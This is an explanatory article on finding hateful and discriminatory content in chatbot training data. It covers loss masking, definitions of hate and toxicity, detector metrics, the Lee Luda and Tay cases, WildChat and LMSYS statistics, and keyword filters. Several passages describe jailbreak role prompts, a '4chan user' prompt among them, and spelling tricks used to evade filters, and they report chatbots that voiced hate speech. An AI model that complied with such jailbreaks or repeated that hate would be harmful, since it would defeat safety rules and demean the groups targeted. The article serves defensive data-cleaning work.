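# Detecting hateful and discriminatory content in dialogue data used to train AI

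## What counts as hateful or discriminatory, and where dialogue data is used

A chatbot produces its replies with a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text, including conversations, to predict what comes next. A dialogue corpus is a collection of recorded or written conversations that developers use to train language models and researchers use to study them. It may contain film subtitles, forum threads or logs of people talking to a chatbot. A turn is one speaker's contribution before the other speaker replies.

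Some of these conversations contain hatred or prejudice. Models can repeat such material and even amplify it, as Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues warned in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021). That same year, the Korean chatbot Lee Luda was taken off Facebook over hate speech. People who prepare dialogue data therefore try to find such material before training. The simplest tool is a keyword filter, which flags or removes any text containing a word on a fixed list. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score new text for a category such as hate. An LLM judge is a large language model that decides whether a text meets a written definition in its prompt. Human reviewers check some of the results. The dataset's makers can then delete what they found, or redact it by removing or masking part of a record and keeping the rest. They can also choose gated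 release, giving the corpus only to applicants who accept conditions or justify their need.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjust it to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The chatbots that Dinan and colleagues surveyed were pretrained on conversations from sources such as Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles. They were then fine-tuned on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of dialogues to develop particular conversational skills.

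Current models are trained in more stages, and most companies don't publish the details. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. It released the data for every stage of a model family, so anyone can check which stages include conversations. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, scientific PDFs and code. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, and it already included dialogue-like material: about 1.1 billion tokens of chat-style instructions and replies, and 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer text that a model derived from Reddit.

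The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example dialogues that show how an assistant should answer. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 trained on 2,152,112 prompts at this stage. About one in seven (302,406) came from WildChat, a public corpus of real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what a good reply looks like but not what makes one reply better than another, which it learns from preference training. Originally, people compared two replies to the same prompt and marked the better one, and training made that reply more likely relative to the other. Ettinger and colleagues mostly did this without human judges. For many prompts, they took the "chosen" reply from a large model and the "rejected" reply from a much smaller one, and for others they had a GPT model judge the candidates. WildChat supplied 30,248 of the 259,922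 prompts. The team had decided early on to cap its share at 35%, adding in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, including ordinary chat prompts, and is rewarded for answers that score well.

The largest companies don't need WildChat because they have their own chat logs. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on their users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential detail, so outsiders know far less about these companies' dialogue data than about Olmo's.

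### Why it matters who is speaking

A hateful turn has a different effect on the model depending on the stage and on who wrote it. The reason lies in the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it, and mₜ is 1 if the model is trained to predict the token and 0 if it is not. In ordinary pretraining mₜ is 1 for every token, so the model gets better at predicting all of the text, whoever wrote it. In supervised fine-tuning developers usually set mₜ to 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for everything else.

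The recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) is typical. Its training code counts the tokens before the assistant's reply and labels each one −100, a value that the loss calculation ignores. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere also excludes the conversation history and the user's query from the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument that the model should learn to answer questions, and that scoring it on the questions wastes training signal and can lead it to memorise prompts.

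If a user rants about immigrants and the assistant declines to join in, pretraining on the log trains the model to produce both the rant and the refusal. Fine-tuning trains it to produce only the refusal, in response to the rant. If the assistant had instead replied with a cheerful "I agree with you!", each word of the reply would be harmless, but the example would train the model to endorse hatred. Dinan and colleagues call this behaviour in a chatbot the "yea-sayer effect".

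A hateful assistant turn in fine-tuning data is therefore a more direct problem than the same words from a user. Deleting every conversation with a hateful user turn also has a drawback, because it removes the good replies too. In *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023) argued for handling the two sides differently for a similar reason, because users may type anything and the system has to respond acceptably to all of it.

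The prompts and replies in dialogue data can come from very different sources. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept real users' prompts but replaced many replies from older models with new ones from GPT-4.1, so the text people wrote is mainly in the user turns. In the preference data for the "Think" version of the model, they filtered the chosen replies but deliberately left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that a bad rejected reply may provide a useful contrast. By the same logic, a hateful rejected reply could be useful in training.

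The masking convention has exceptions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on the user side of WildChat to simulate users. These models are trained to imitate what users wrote, including abuse. Anyone who cleans a dialogue corpus for general release cannot know which side a later developer will train on.

### Hate, discrimination, profanity and toxicity

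International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are, such as their race, religion or gender. The UN does not offer this as a legal definition, and it leaves out remarks about states, public officials and religious doctrine. It therefore covers insults to a religion's believers but not to its doctrine.

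That definition covers two kinds of expression that a detector may need to separate. Hateful expression attacks or dehumanises people because of a group trait such as race, religion, sex or disability. Discriminatory expression treats a group as inferior or stereotypes it, whether or not the speaker means to attack. Deng and colleagues similarly separate abusive content from unfairness. Their example of unfairness is the claim that housewives can only live on their husbands, which a person could say in a friendly tone.

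Company policies tend to be firmer on attacks than on stereotypes. OpenAI's current moderation guide defines hate as content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred on one of eight grounds: race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Hateful content about a group outside the list (the guide's example is chess players) counts as harassment. The guide has no separate category for stereotypes. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy does prohibit "harmful stereotypes", but defines them as dehumanising comparisons that have historically been used against a particular group. An earlier version also prohibited general statements of inferiority, and gave the belief that males are superior to females as an example. The current version has dropped that wording, though it still bars insults about a group's intelligence. A policy change can therefore make a forbidden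 sentence allowed, while a classifier trained on labels that follow the old policy will keep flagging it.

Profanity is swearing and obscene words, whoever or whatever they are aimed at. A slur is a word that demeans people for a group trait, and it may or may not also be a swear word. Text can be hateful without containing either. Implicit hate conveys a hateful meaning without an openly hateful word, and coded language uses ordinary or altered words whose meaning is clear only to people who know the code.

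Many detectors score toxicity, a broad label that usually covers insults, profanity and threats as well as hate, and often sexual content. Much of its meaning comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, which is the closest of these to hate. Perspective API will go offline after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its influence on training data will last longer. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, and in 29 of them researchers used it to filter training text.

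Hartmann and colleagues doubt that Jigsaw ever defined toxicity clearly enough. Its published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions to annotators accepted either. It is also doubtful that such comments drive people away, since in one experiment people spent less time on their social media feeds after researchers removed the toxic posts. A more serious problem for dialogue data is that some researchers report toxicity scores as measures of hate speech, although text can be toxic without targeting a group. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 4,121 of the human-labelled texts had no target group, and annotators marked 38% of those as toxic.

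Readers may draw these boundaries differently. Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, describe the limits of what is offensive as subjective and culturally dependent. Even so, four invented turns are enough to show how the terms differ.

| Invented turn | Hateful? | Discriminatory? | Profanity? | Toxicity score |
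|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You jammy bastard, you actually passed!" | No | No | Yes | Often too high |
| "Women are wonderful colleagues, just too gentle for police work." | No | Yes | No | Probably low |
| "My manager called me a [racial slur] and HR laughed it off." | No | No | Quoted slur | Often too high |
| "I know where you park. Tonight I'm breaking your legs." | No | No | No | Rightly high |

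The congratulation is a problem only for a detector that relies on swear words. *Something Just Like TRuST* notes this fault in Perspective. Meta's rules on hateful conduct cover swearing only when it targets people for a protected trait.

The remark about police work is the hardest to classify. It contains no insult, and the speaker may think it a compliment. The UN's wording plausibly covers it as biased language about people because of their gender, but Meta explicitly allows arguments for gender-based limits on law enforcement jobs. A dataset maker who wants to find such turns has to include them explicitly in the labeling rules, because a policy borrowed from a platform may well not cover them.

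The complaint contains the worst word of the four, but it objects to racism. Meta permits slurs in posts that condemn or report them, if the speaker's intention is clear. A keyword filter with that slur on its list still removes the complaint. Classifiers also make this mistake. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labels replies opposing hate as hateful.

The threat is the most dangerous turn in the table, but it is not hate speech under the UN's or OpenAI's definition because nothing ties it to a group trait. OpenAI classifies such threats as "harassment/threatening". A developer may well want to remove it from the corpus, but counting it as hate would inflate any estimate of how much prejudice the data contains.

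### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 turns, of which careful readers would call 100 hateful, and a detector flags 200. The counts below are invented.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 120 harmless turns that the detector flagged are false positives, and the 20 hateful turns it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of all items in the category that the detector flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single figure called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.53 here.

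Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless for rare content, because a detector that never flags anything would get 99% of the turns right, more than the 98.6% this detector gets.

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a turn is flagged. A higher threshold tends to remove false positives and add false negatives. In data cleaning, a false negative leaves a hateful turn in the corpus, while a false positive may delete a harmless conversation, such as the complaint about the manager.

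Precision also depends on how common hate is in the data, so published figures are easy to misread. The detector above wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless turns. On a test set of 10,000 turns, half of them hateful, the same error rates would mean it finds 4,000 hateful turns and wrongly flags about 61 harmless ones, which raises its precision from 40% to 98.5%. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against an evenly split dataset, although no real corpus is split that way.

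## How hateful content gets into dialogue data

Hateful content reaches dialogue corpora mainly through private messages between people, public forum threads, bots that learn from their users, and logs of people talking to chatbots. The route affects who wrote the hateful content, who had a chance to notice it, and whether the model imitates it.

### Private messages: the Lee Luda case

People write things to a partner or a close friend that they would not post in public, and no moderator reads these messages. Developers rarely get hold of them, but the South Korean startup Scatter Lab did. Its app Science of Love estimated the affection between two people from their chats on KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messenger. Users submitted the chats, including the other person's messages.

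Scatter Lab used these chats to build Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes the later investigation by South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. Scatter Lab first trained a model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It then put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database of possible replies. Unlike current chatbots, which compose their replies token by token, Luda replied by picking one of those messages and sending it, according to the regulator.

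Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda appeared on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020 and attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. In one screenshot it said it "really hates" lesbians and finds them "disgusting", according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). It also used a Korean racial slur for Black people, and when a user asked about trans people it replied "Yuck, I really hate them", according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'hates lesbians' and using racist slurs* (2021). Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on January 11, 2021. Four days later it decided to discard the database and the model, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

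In April 2021 the commission imposed sanctions of 103.3 million won (about $93,000) on Scatter Lab for eight violations of privacy law. The company had relied on a clause about "new service development" in its apps' terms, but the commission decided that users could not have foreseen from this clause that their chats would train a chatbot. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists other violations, such as using information about people's sex lives without separate consent and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also shared 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and some showed whether the people were friends or lovers.

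About 300 users also joined the first round of a collective suit in January 2021, as Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs in a class action. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent, and rejected its arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that the training counted as scientific research. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025).

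The sanctions and the judgment both concerned personal data. Neither penalised Scatter Lab for what Luda said about lesbians or Black people.

### Did users teach Luda to hate?

A common explanation at the time was that users had corrupted Luda. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021), for example, describes users training Luda to produce hate speech against women, sexual minorities, foreigners and disabled people.

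This doesn't fit well with how Luda worked. If Luda could only send messages from its database, users could influence which message it picked but not add new ones. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, also denied that Luda immediately learned from its conversations, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). We have only the company's word for this, but the denial went against its interests, since it leaves Scatter Lab's own data as the most likely source of the problem.

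Some users sought bad replies from Luda by asking about minorities, and others swapped tips online for getting it to talk about sex. Dinan and colleagues cite Luda as an example of a system that users can push into unsafe responses with adversarial prompts. But a prompt affects only the conversation it appears in, unlike training, which affects what the bot says to everyone. The evidence suggests that users drew out prejudice that Luda could already express.

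The original messages may not all have been hateful. "Yuck, I really hate them" doesn't mention a group, and the woman who first typed it could have been talking about cockroaches. In that case, it became an attack on trans people only when the software matched it to a question about them, and nobody could have found the problem by reading the database one message at a time. By the regulator's account, though, the racial slur must have been in a stored message.

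It is also unclear how often Luda said such things, because the public evidence is mostly screenshots that users chose to share. Kim told Chea (2021), in an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or composites. But Kim was answering a question about personal data, and the company had already apologised for the discriminatory remarks.

In the same interview Kim explained why the original safeguard had failed. Scatter Lab had run a pilot with about 2,000 people for six months, picked out "biased and violent keywords" from their conversations and banned Luda from using them. About 820,000 people then talked to Luda, and they found many ways around a list based on 2,000. (The next section looks at keyword filters in detail, including a study of a Korean messenger corpus.)

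For the new version, Scatter Lab asked Science of Love users for consent again and began training Luda to write sentences that were not in its database. It also planned to have three people use a written guideline to check whether each piece of data was discriminatory. Generating new sentences should help prevent leaks of private messages, but it does less to reduce prejudice, because a model trained on prejudiced messages can produce the same prejudice in new words. Any reduction in prejudice therefore depended mostly on the three reviewers. Kim admitted that their job was hard, since a sentence like "I don't like that person" may or may not be discriminatory depending on the context.

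Scatter Lab was testing Luda 2.0 with the public by August 2022, as Cha reported in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. Luda was still in service in September 2023, when KISO (2023), a South Korean industry body for internet self-regulation, published ethics guidelines for chatbots.

### Public forum threads

Forum threads are much easier to get than private messages. A developer downloads an archive of posts and splits each thread into chains in which every comment answers the one before. The developer then trains a model to produce each comment from the comments above it. Nobody has to label the data, which Dinan and colleagues describe as one of the approach's main attractions. Their examples of chatbots trained this way include Microsoft's DialoGPT, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot.

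If someone posts a racist joke and ten people applaud, a model trained on the thread learns from the joke and from ten examples of how to respond to one. The people in the thread were talking to a community with its own standards, not trying to show an assistant how to behave. Members of that community are less likely to complain about hatred they enjoy.

The BlenderBot series still had trouble when Meta released a public demonstration of BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. The chatbot almost immediately began giving offensive replies, some of them anti-Semitic, according to *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022). This doesn't prove that forum data was to blame. Dinan and colleagues had warned a year earlier that looking for causes only in the data would be too simple, because choices about the model can amplify a bias in the data.

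Chatbots trained mainly on raw Reddit threads now belong to history, but developers still use text derived from Reddit, as in Olmo 3's midtraining.

### Bots that learn from their users

A bot can also pick up hateful content after its release, when the developer's software stores users' messages and reuses them in replies or trains the model on them. The bot may then repeat one person's abuse to thousands of others. If the software updates the model automatically, nobody reviews the new training data, and a coordinated group can supply a lot of it.

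The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and shut down within 16 hours. According to The Korea Herald, users of an anonymous bulletin board popular with Islamophobes and white supremacists deliberately trained Tay to make racist remarks. Dinan and colleagues reproduce a tweet in which Tay said it hated feminists and that they should all burn in hell. They use the name "Instigator (Tay) effect", after this case, for when a system produces harmful content itself.

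The story of users corrupting a bot fits Tay better than Luda, but "trained" is imprecise here too, because people use it both for changing what a model has learned and for steering it within a single conversation. Dinan and colleagues mention Tay alongside Luda as a bot vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which can work even on a system that learns nothing from its users. It is unclear from the news reports how much of Tay's output came from learning and how much from prompting.

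Much more often, the developer saves the conversations and uses some of them months later to train the next model. Kim planned something like this for Luda, with users' "hostile attacks" as training material. The delay gives the developer time to remove the worst material, or to label it so that an insult can become an example of something the bot should handle politely.

### Logs of people talking to chatbots

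All six companies that King and colleagues reviewed in 2025 appeared to train on users' chat logs by default. Outsiders can't measure how much hateful content those logs contain, so the best evidence comes from public corpora.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations, and anyone could use them without an account. Users first had to accept an agreement about data collection, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish or share their data. This request for consent was far more explicit than Scatter Lab's clause about new services.

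Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected about 2.7 million exchanges, each a user's message and the chatbot's reply. They joined these into conversations by matching earlier text, IP addresses and browser details, and used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal information. The public release contained 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on WildChat and five other datasets:

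| Dataset | Source of the prompts | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | Expert writers | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared their chats | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to chatbot demonstration and comparison sites | 3.08% | 4.12% |
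| WildChat | Anonymous users of a free chatbot | 6.05% | 5.18% |

The classifier flags very little in prompts that people or models wrote for a dataset, and far more in the two logs of strangers using a chatbot. This pattern is clear even though the figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a sample of only 1,000 examples. ShareGPT also has real chats, but people probably don't share the ones that would embarrass them.

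These rates include much more than hate. OpenAI's classifier labelled 88.51% of WildChat's toxic user turns as sexual. In a separate breakdown of WildChat by category, hate accounts for 0.14% and sexual content for 5.93%, although Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether this covers user turns, chatbot turns or both. Detoxify, a second classifier that often disagreed with OpenAI's, put identity attack, its closest category to hate, at 0.38%. Discriminatory remarks are even harder to count because OpenAI's classifier has no separate category for stereotypes.

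Toxic conversations are probably also more common in WildChat than in ordinary chatbot use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Links to the chatbots spread on Reddit, so some communities there may be overrepresented.

Chatbot turns need checking as carefully as user turns, because fine-tuning usually trains on them. In WildChat, chatbot turns were toxic more often than user turns in April and May 2023. The toxic share of chatbot turns dropped sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June. Logs from the same website can therefore differ a lot in toxicity depending on which version of the model was answering.

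Many of the toxic replies came from jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Users often copied them word for word from the internet. One told the model to play a "4chan user", referring to an anonymous message board notorious for offensive posts. Fifty-six users sent this prompt a total of 408 times, and at least one of the two classifiers flagged 60.78% of the replies. A developer who fine-tunes on such conversations without filtering them trains the new model to comply with jailbreaks. A later section covers how dataset makers handle this material, including WildChat's restricted version.

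### Hostility in LMSYS-Chat-1M

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, September 2026) examines what users do in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has 777,453 conversations and about 1.5 million user turns. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and involve 25 models. Most come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test and compare chatbots.

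The researchers measured how often users mistreat the assistant, rather than how often they express hatred of a group. To detect mistreatment, they used the OpenAI moderation labels that come with the corpus and a list of word patterns for insults, threats, jailbreaks and other pressure directed at the model.

The moderation labels flagged 3.65% of user turns, fairly close to the 3.08% that Zhao and colleagues found in their small sample. Again, most of the flagged content was sexual, at 2.58% of turns, while harassment and hate together came to 1.10%. The word patterns flagged 2.12%, but these were mostly different turns, and only about a tenth of them also had a harassment or hate label.

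To find out why, Zeng and colleagues had an LLM judge read 223 turns that had a harassment or hate label but matched none of the word patterns. The content was directed at the assistant in only 8.1% of them. In most of the rest, the user asked the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke or a "toxic" remark in the voice of some group. Such a request can be polite, and if the model complies, the worst text in the conversation is in the assistant's turn. A developer who checks only what users typed will miss it.

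After correcting for false positives, Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreat the assistant in 0.90% of their turns. The true figure could be higher, because they checked 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four.

The judge accepted only one of the 76 matches from the researchers' patterns for identity hate. It had been told to accept only hostility that users expressed in their own voice and aimed at the assistant, so fiction, quotations and translation requests counted as errors even if they contained real hatred of a group. The result is therefore weaker evidence against word lists than the figure suggests. The researchers treated this category as noise.

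Users harassed claude-1 in 0.54% of conversations and fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model, in 7.21%. Some of the hostility built up during conversations, perhaps because worse models annoy people more, but most of the variation between models was already there in the first user turn, before the model had replied. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the variation mainly reflects who each model attracts, although they can't fully separate this from users tailoring their prompts to the model. They also warn that people testing chatbots are not typical users, so a developer can't assume that another log will have the same rates.

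More than a third of flagged turns (37.4%) were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn, largely because people kept pasting the same jailbreaks. A developer can remove those copies with ordinary deduplication before running a hate detector.

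## Keyword filters: what they catch, miss and wrongly remove

Scatter Lab's first safeguard for Luda was a keyword filter, and other developers have cleaned training data in the same way. The procedure has three steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that different ways of writing a word look the same to the software. This usually means converting capitals to lower case. It may also mean stripping punctuation, shortening repeated letters or changing digits back to the letters they resemble.
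2. Compare the text with the list. The software can look for whole words only, or for any run of letters, even inside a longer word.
3. If something matches, mask the word, delete the turn, or delete the whole conversation or web page.

Searching inside words catches compounds, but it also flags harmless words. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes WordFilter, a list of about 70 terms that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote to stop Twitter bots from producing hate speech by accident. WordFilter blocks "homology" and "Scunthorpe", an English town with a vulgar word in the middle of its name. Yet it allows sentences of the form "all [ethnic group] are [vulgarity]", because Kazemi left ordinary vulgarities off the list. Normalisation can also cause false matches. If the software deletes spaces to catch swear words typed with spaces between the letters, "this hit" becomes "thishit",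 which contains a swear word.

Keyword filters are cheap and fast. Looking up a word takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, whereas a classifier or an LLM judge has to run a model on every turn. Nobody has to label training examples. The filter's owner can see which word caused a deletion, take it off the list and run the filter again. The same list will also give the same results in ten years, when Perspective API will no longer be available.

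Outsiders often can't check a filter so easily. In 2023 the South Korean portal Daum hid comments containing an insult to supporters of former president Moon Jae-in, but not comments comparing two other former presidents to a rat and a chicken (Kim, 2023, *Why is “jwiBaky” allowed, but not “daeggaeMoon” in Daum News comments?*). Daum's owner, Kakao, said the hidden insult includes a vulgar word for "head", while the others only mention animals. Neither Daum nor its rival Naver would publish its list, for fear that people would exploit it. Dataset makers have less need for secrecy, because people can't change what they wrote once the corpus is finished.

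### Profanity and prejudice in a Korean messenger corpus

How well a list works depends on what it is looking for. Go, Nam and Song (2022), in *Unethical Expressions in Messenger Talks for Interactive Artificial Intelligence*, examined a corpus of private messenger chats that South Korea's National Institute of Korean Language built in 2019. It has about 1.4 million words, counting as a word whatever stands between two spaces. The researchers, from Kyungpook National University, collected four types of what they call unethical expressions:

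| Type | Expressions | Total words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 2,769 | 2,842 | 1.0 |
| Aggressive | 74 | 136 | 1.8 |
| Sexual | 29 | 146 | 5.0 |
| Hateful or discriminatory | 172 | 1,347 | 7.8 |

Almost every profanity is a single word, so a keyword list will find it if the spelling matches. But discriminatory expressions average nearly eight words, and the prejudice usually comes from how the words combine. In one chat, someone tells a friend never to go to China, then says it is really dirty and even drinking water is hard to get. A list containing "China", "dirty" and "water" would also flag a lot of innocent talk about holidays. Go and colleagues also found that discriminatory remarks tend to run over several messages, a problem covered in a later section.

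A word list would still find some of the 172. People in the corpus used slurs for Japanese and Chinese people, and a derogatory word for Korean men appeared 19 times. Single words like this were especially common in remarks about gender, while remarks about nationality and race were mostly longer phrases. A word list would therefore make gender look like a more prominent target of prejudice than it is. Expressions about nationality and race take up 769 words in the corpus, compared with 314 for those about gender.

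Some of the longer remarks followed set patterns, such as "I can't help being prejudiced against X" or "I don't mean to think badly of X, but". A dataset maker could search for these patterns with any group's name in place of X. That would extend the filter slightly beyond single words, but it wouldn't find the conversation about China.

Profanity makes up 91% of all the expressions in the table, so a filter that caught every profanity and nothing else would have 91% recall for "unethical expressions" and 0% for discrimination. Anyone testing a filter therefore needs to measure recall separately for each type of expression.

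All the discriminatory expressions in the corpus targeted people outside the conversation. Go and colleagues explain that friends tend to be of similar age, sex and region, so they feel little need to hold back and often don't notice that what they say is prejudiced. As support, they cite a survey by South Korea's National Human Rights Commission in which private messengers ranked last among the online places where people had encountered hate speech, while broadcasting ranked first among the offline ones. Yet in an earlier study, the researchers found more unethical expressions in messenger chats than in broadcasts.

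This evidence is indirect. "Unethical expressions" include swearing, and people may not count a friend's swearing as hate speech. People who insult each other's group may also not stay friends for long. Either way, a dataset maker can't expect to find this prejudice by looking for quarrels or complaints in the chat.

### Harmless uses of listed words

Even for profanity, a word list makes many mistakes. The Korean verb for "to be crazy" can be an insult, but people also use it for emphasis, as in "the weather is crazy". Words from this family appeared 678 times in the messenger corpus. By the table in the study, 252 of these uses were unethical and 426 were mere emphasis. (The running text gives 273 unethical uses, which doesn't fit the total.) If a filter flagged the whole family, its precision would be

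252 ÷ 678 = 37%,

so nearly two in three deletions would be mistakes.

A vulgar Korean intensifier works somewhat better as a filter keyword. Go and colleagues judged 808 of its 1,401 uses (58%) unethical. Most of the harmless uses came from a slang word meaning roughly "damn tasty", which occurred 345 times. They judged every use of another common swear word unethical.

Leaving the ambiguous words off the list also causes errors. Suppose a filter can match every spelling and these two families are the only ambiguous ones. With both on the list, it flags 3,788 expressions, 2,769 of them real profanities, for full recall and 73% precision. Without them, it flags nothing wrongly but misses 1,060 profanities, and its recall falls to 62%. Neither version is useful for finding hate, since most swearing isn't about a group.

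Adding words about targeted groups to a keyword filter helps it find text about those groups, but doesn't help it separate the people who hate a group from the people who belong to it. In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) compared Reddit forums devoted to hating Black people, fat people or women with forums that supported those groups. They used a statistical model to find the 15 most characteristic words of each forum. The two forums about weight shared 13 of these words, including "diet", "eating" and "body", and the two about women shared ten.

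### Altered spellings

A keyword filter misses spellings that aren't on its list, and people spell the same word in many ways. In the messenger corpus, a common Korean insult had about one distinct spelling for every two appearances. Some of these spellings came from typing quickly, such as writing only the first consonant of each syllable. On public sites, people also change spellings deliberately to get past filters.

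Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, sorted the tricks that Korean speakers use into five classes, based on real posts from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. They give mild English equivalents:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling, but not the sound | "crazy cat" becomes "krazy kat" |
| Characters, for ones that look similar | "hate speech" becomes "h@te sp33ch" |
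| Language or script | "see you tomorrow" becomes "see you mañana" |
| Order or spacing | "funny sentence" becomes "fnuny sentnece" |
| Nothing, but symbols are added | "what a fool" becomes "what ♡ a 《fool》" |

Normalisation can undo some disguised spellings, since software can easily turn "@" back into "a" or delete a heart. Korean allows many more variations than English, though, because its writing system combines several letters into each syllable block, and a writer can change any of them. Adding every variant to the list also makes the filter remove harmless text. For example, the number 18 sounds like a Korean swear word, and people type it as one. Ko and Shin (2024), in *Token-Based Classification and Dataset Construction for Detecting Modified Profanity*, contrast a comment that uses it this way with a news item about 18-year-olds applying for civil service jobs, both of which a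 filter with "18" on its list would remove.

Altered spellings can also defeat classifiers. Lee and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier on ordinary Korean sentences, and it got an F1 score of 95 on similar sentences but only 54 on altered ones. Training on altered text instead raised the second score to 90. The test was hard because each sentence combined two to four classes of alteration, which is probably more than most people use. Still, the result suggests that replacing a keyword list with a classifier isn't enough unless the classifier has been trained on altered text.

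The source of a corpus affects how many disguised words to expect. Go and colleagues found fewer variants in private chats than researchers report for news comments, and they attribute this to the fact that messaging apps don't ban words. On comment sites, users keep inventing new variants as moderators add earlier ones to the list of banned words. Naver's first comment filter used a word list, which the researchers say had little effect. The company has since replaced it with a system that considers context.

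Moderated sites remove many plainly spelled slurs before a dataset maker collects the text. If a keyword filter for such slurs then finds almost nothing, that isn't evidence that the corpus is free of hateful content.

### Updating a list with word embeddings

Someone has to keep adding new insults and spellings, and software can at least suggest candidates. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, did this with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the text around it, so that words people use in similar ways get similar numbers. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is cosine similarity:

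cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

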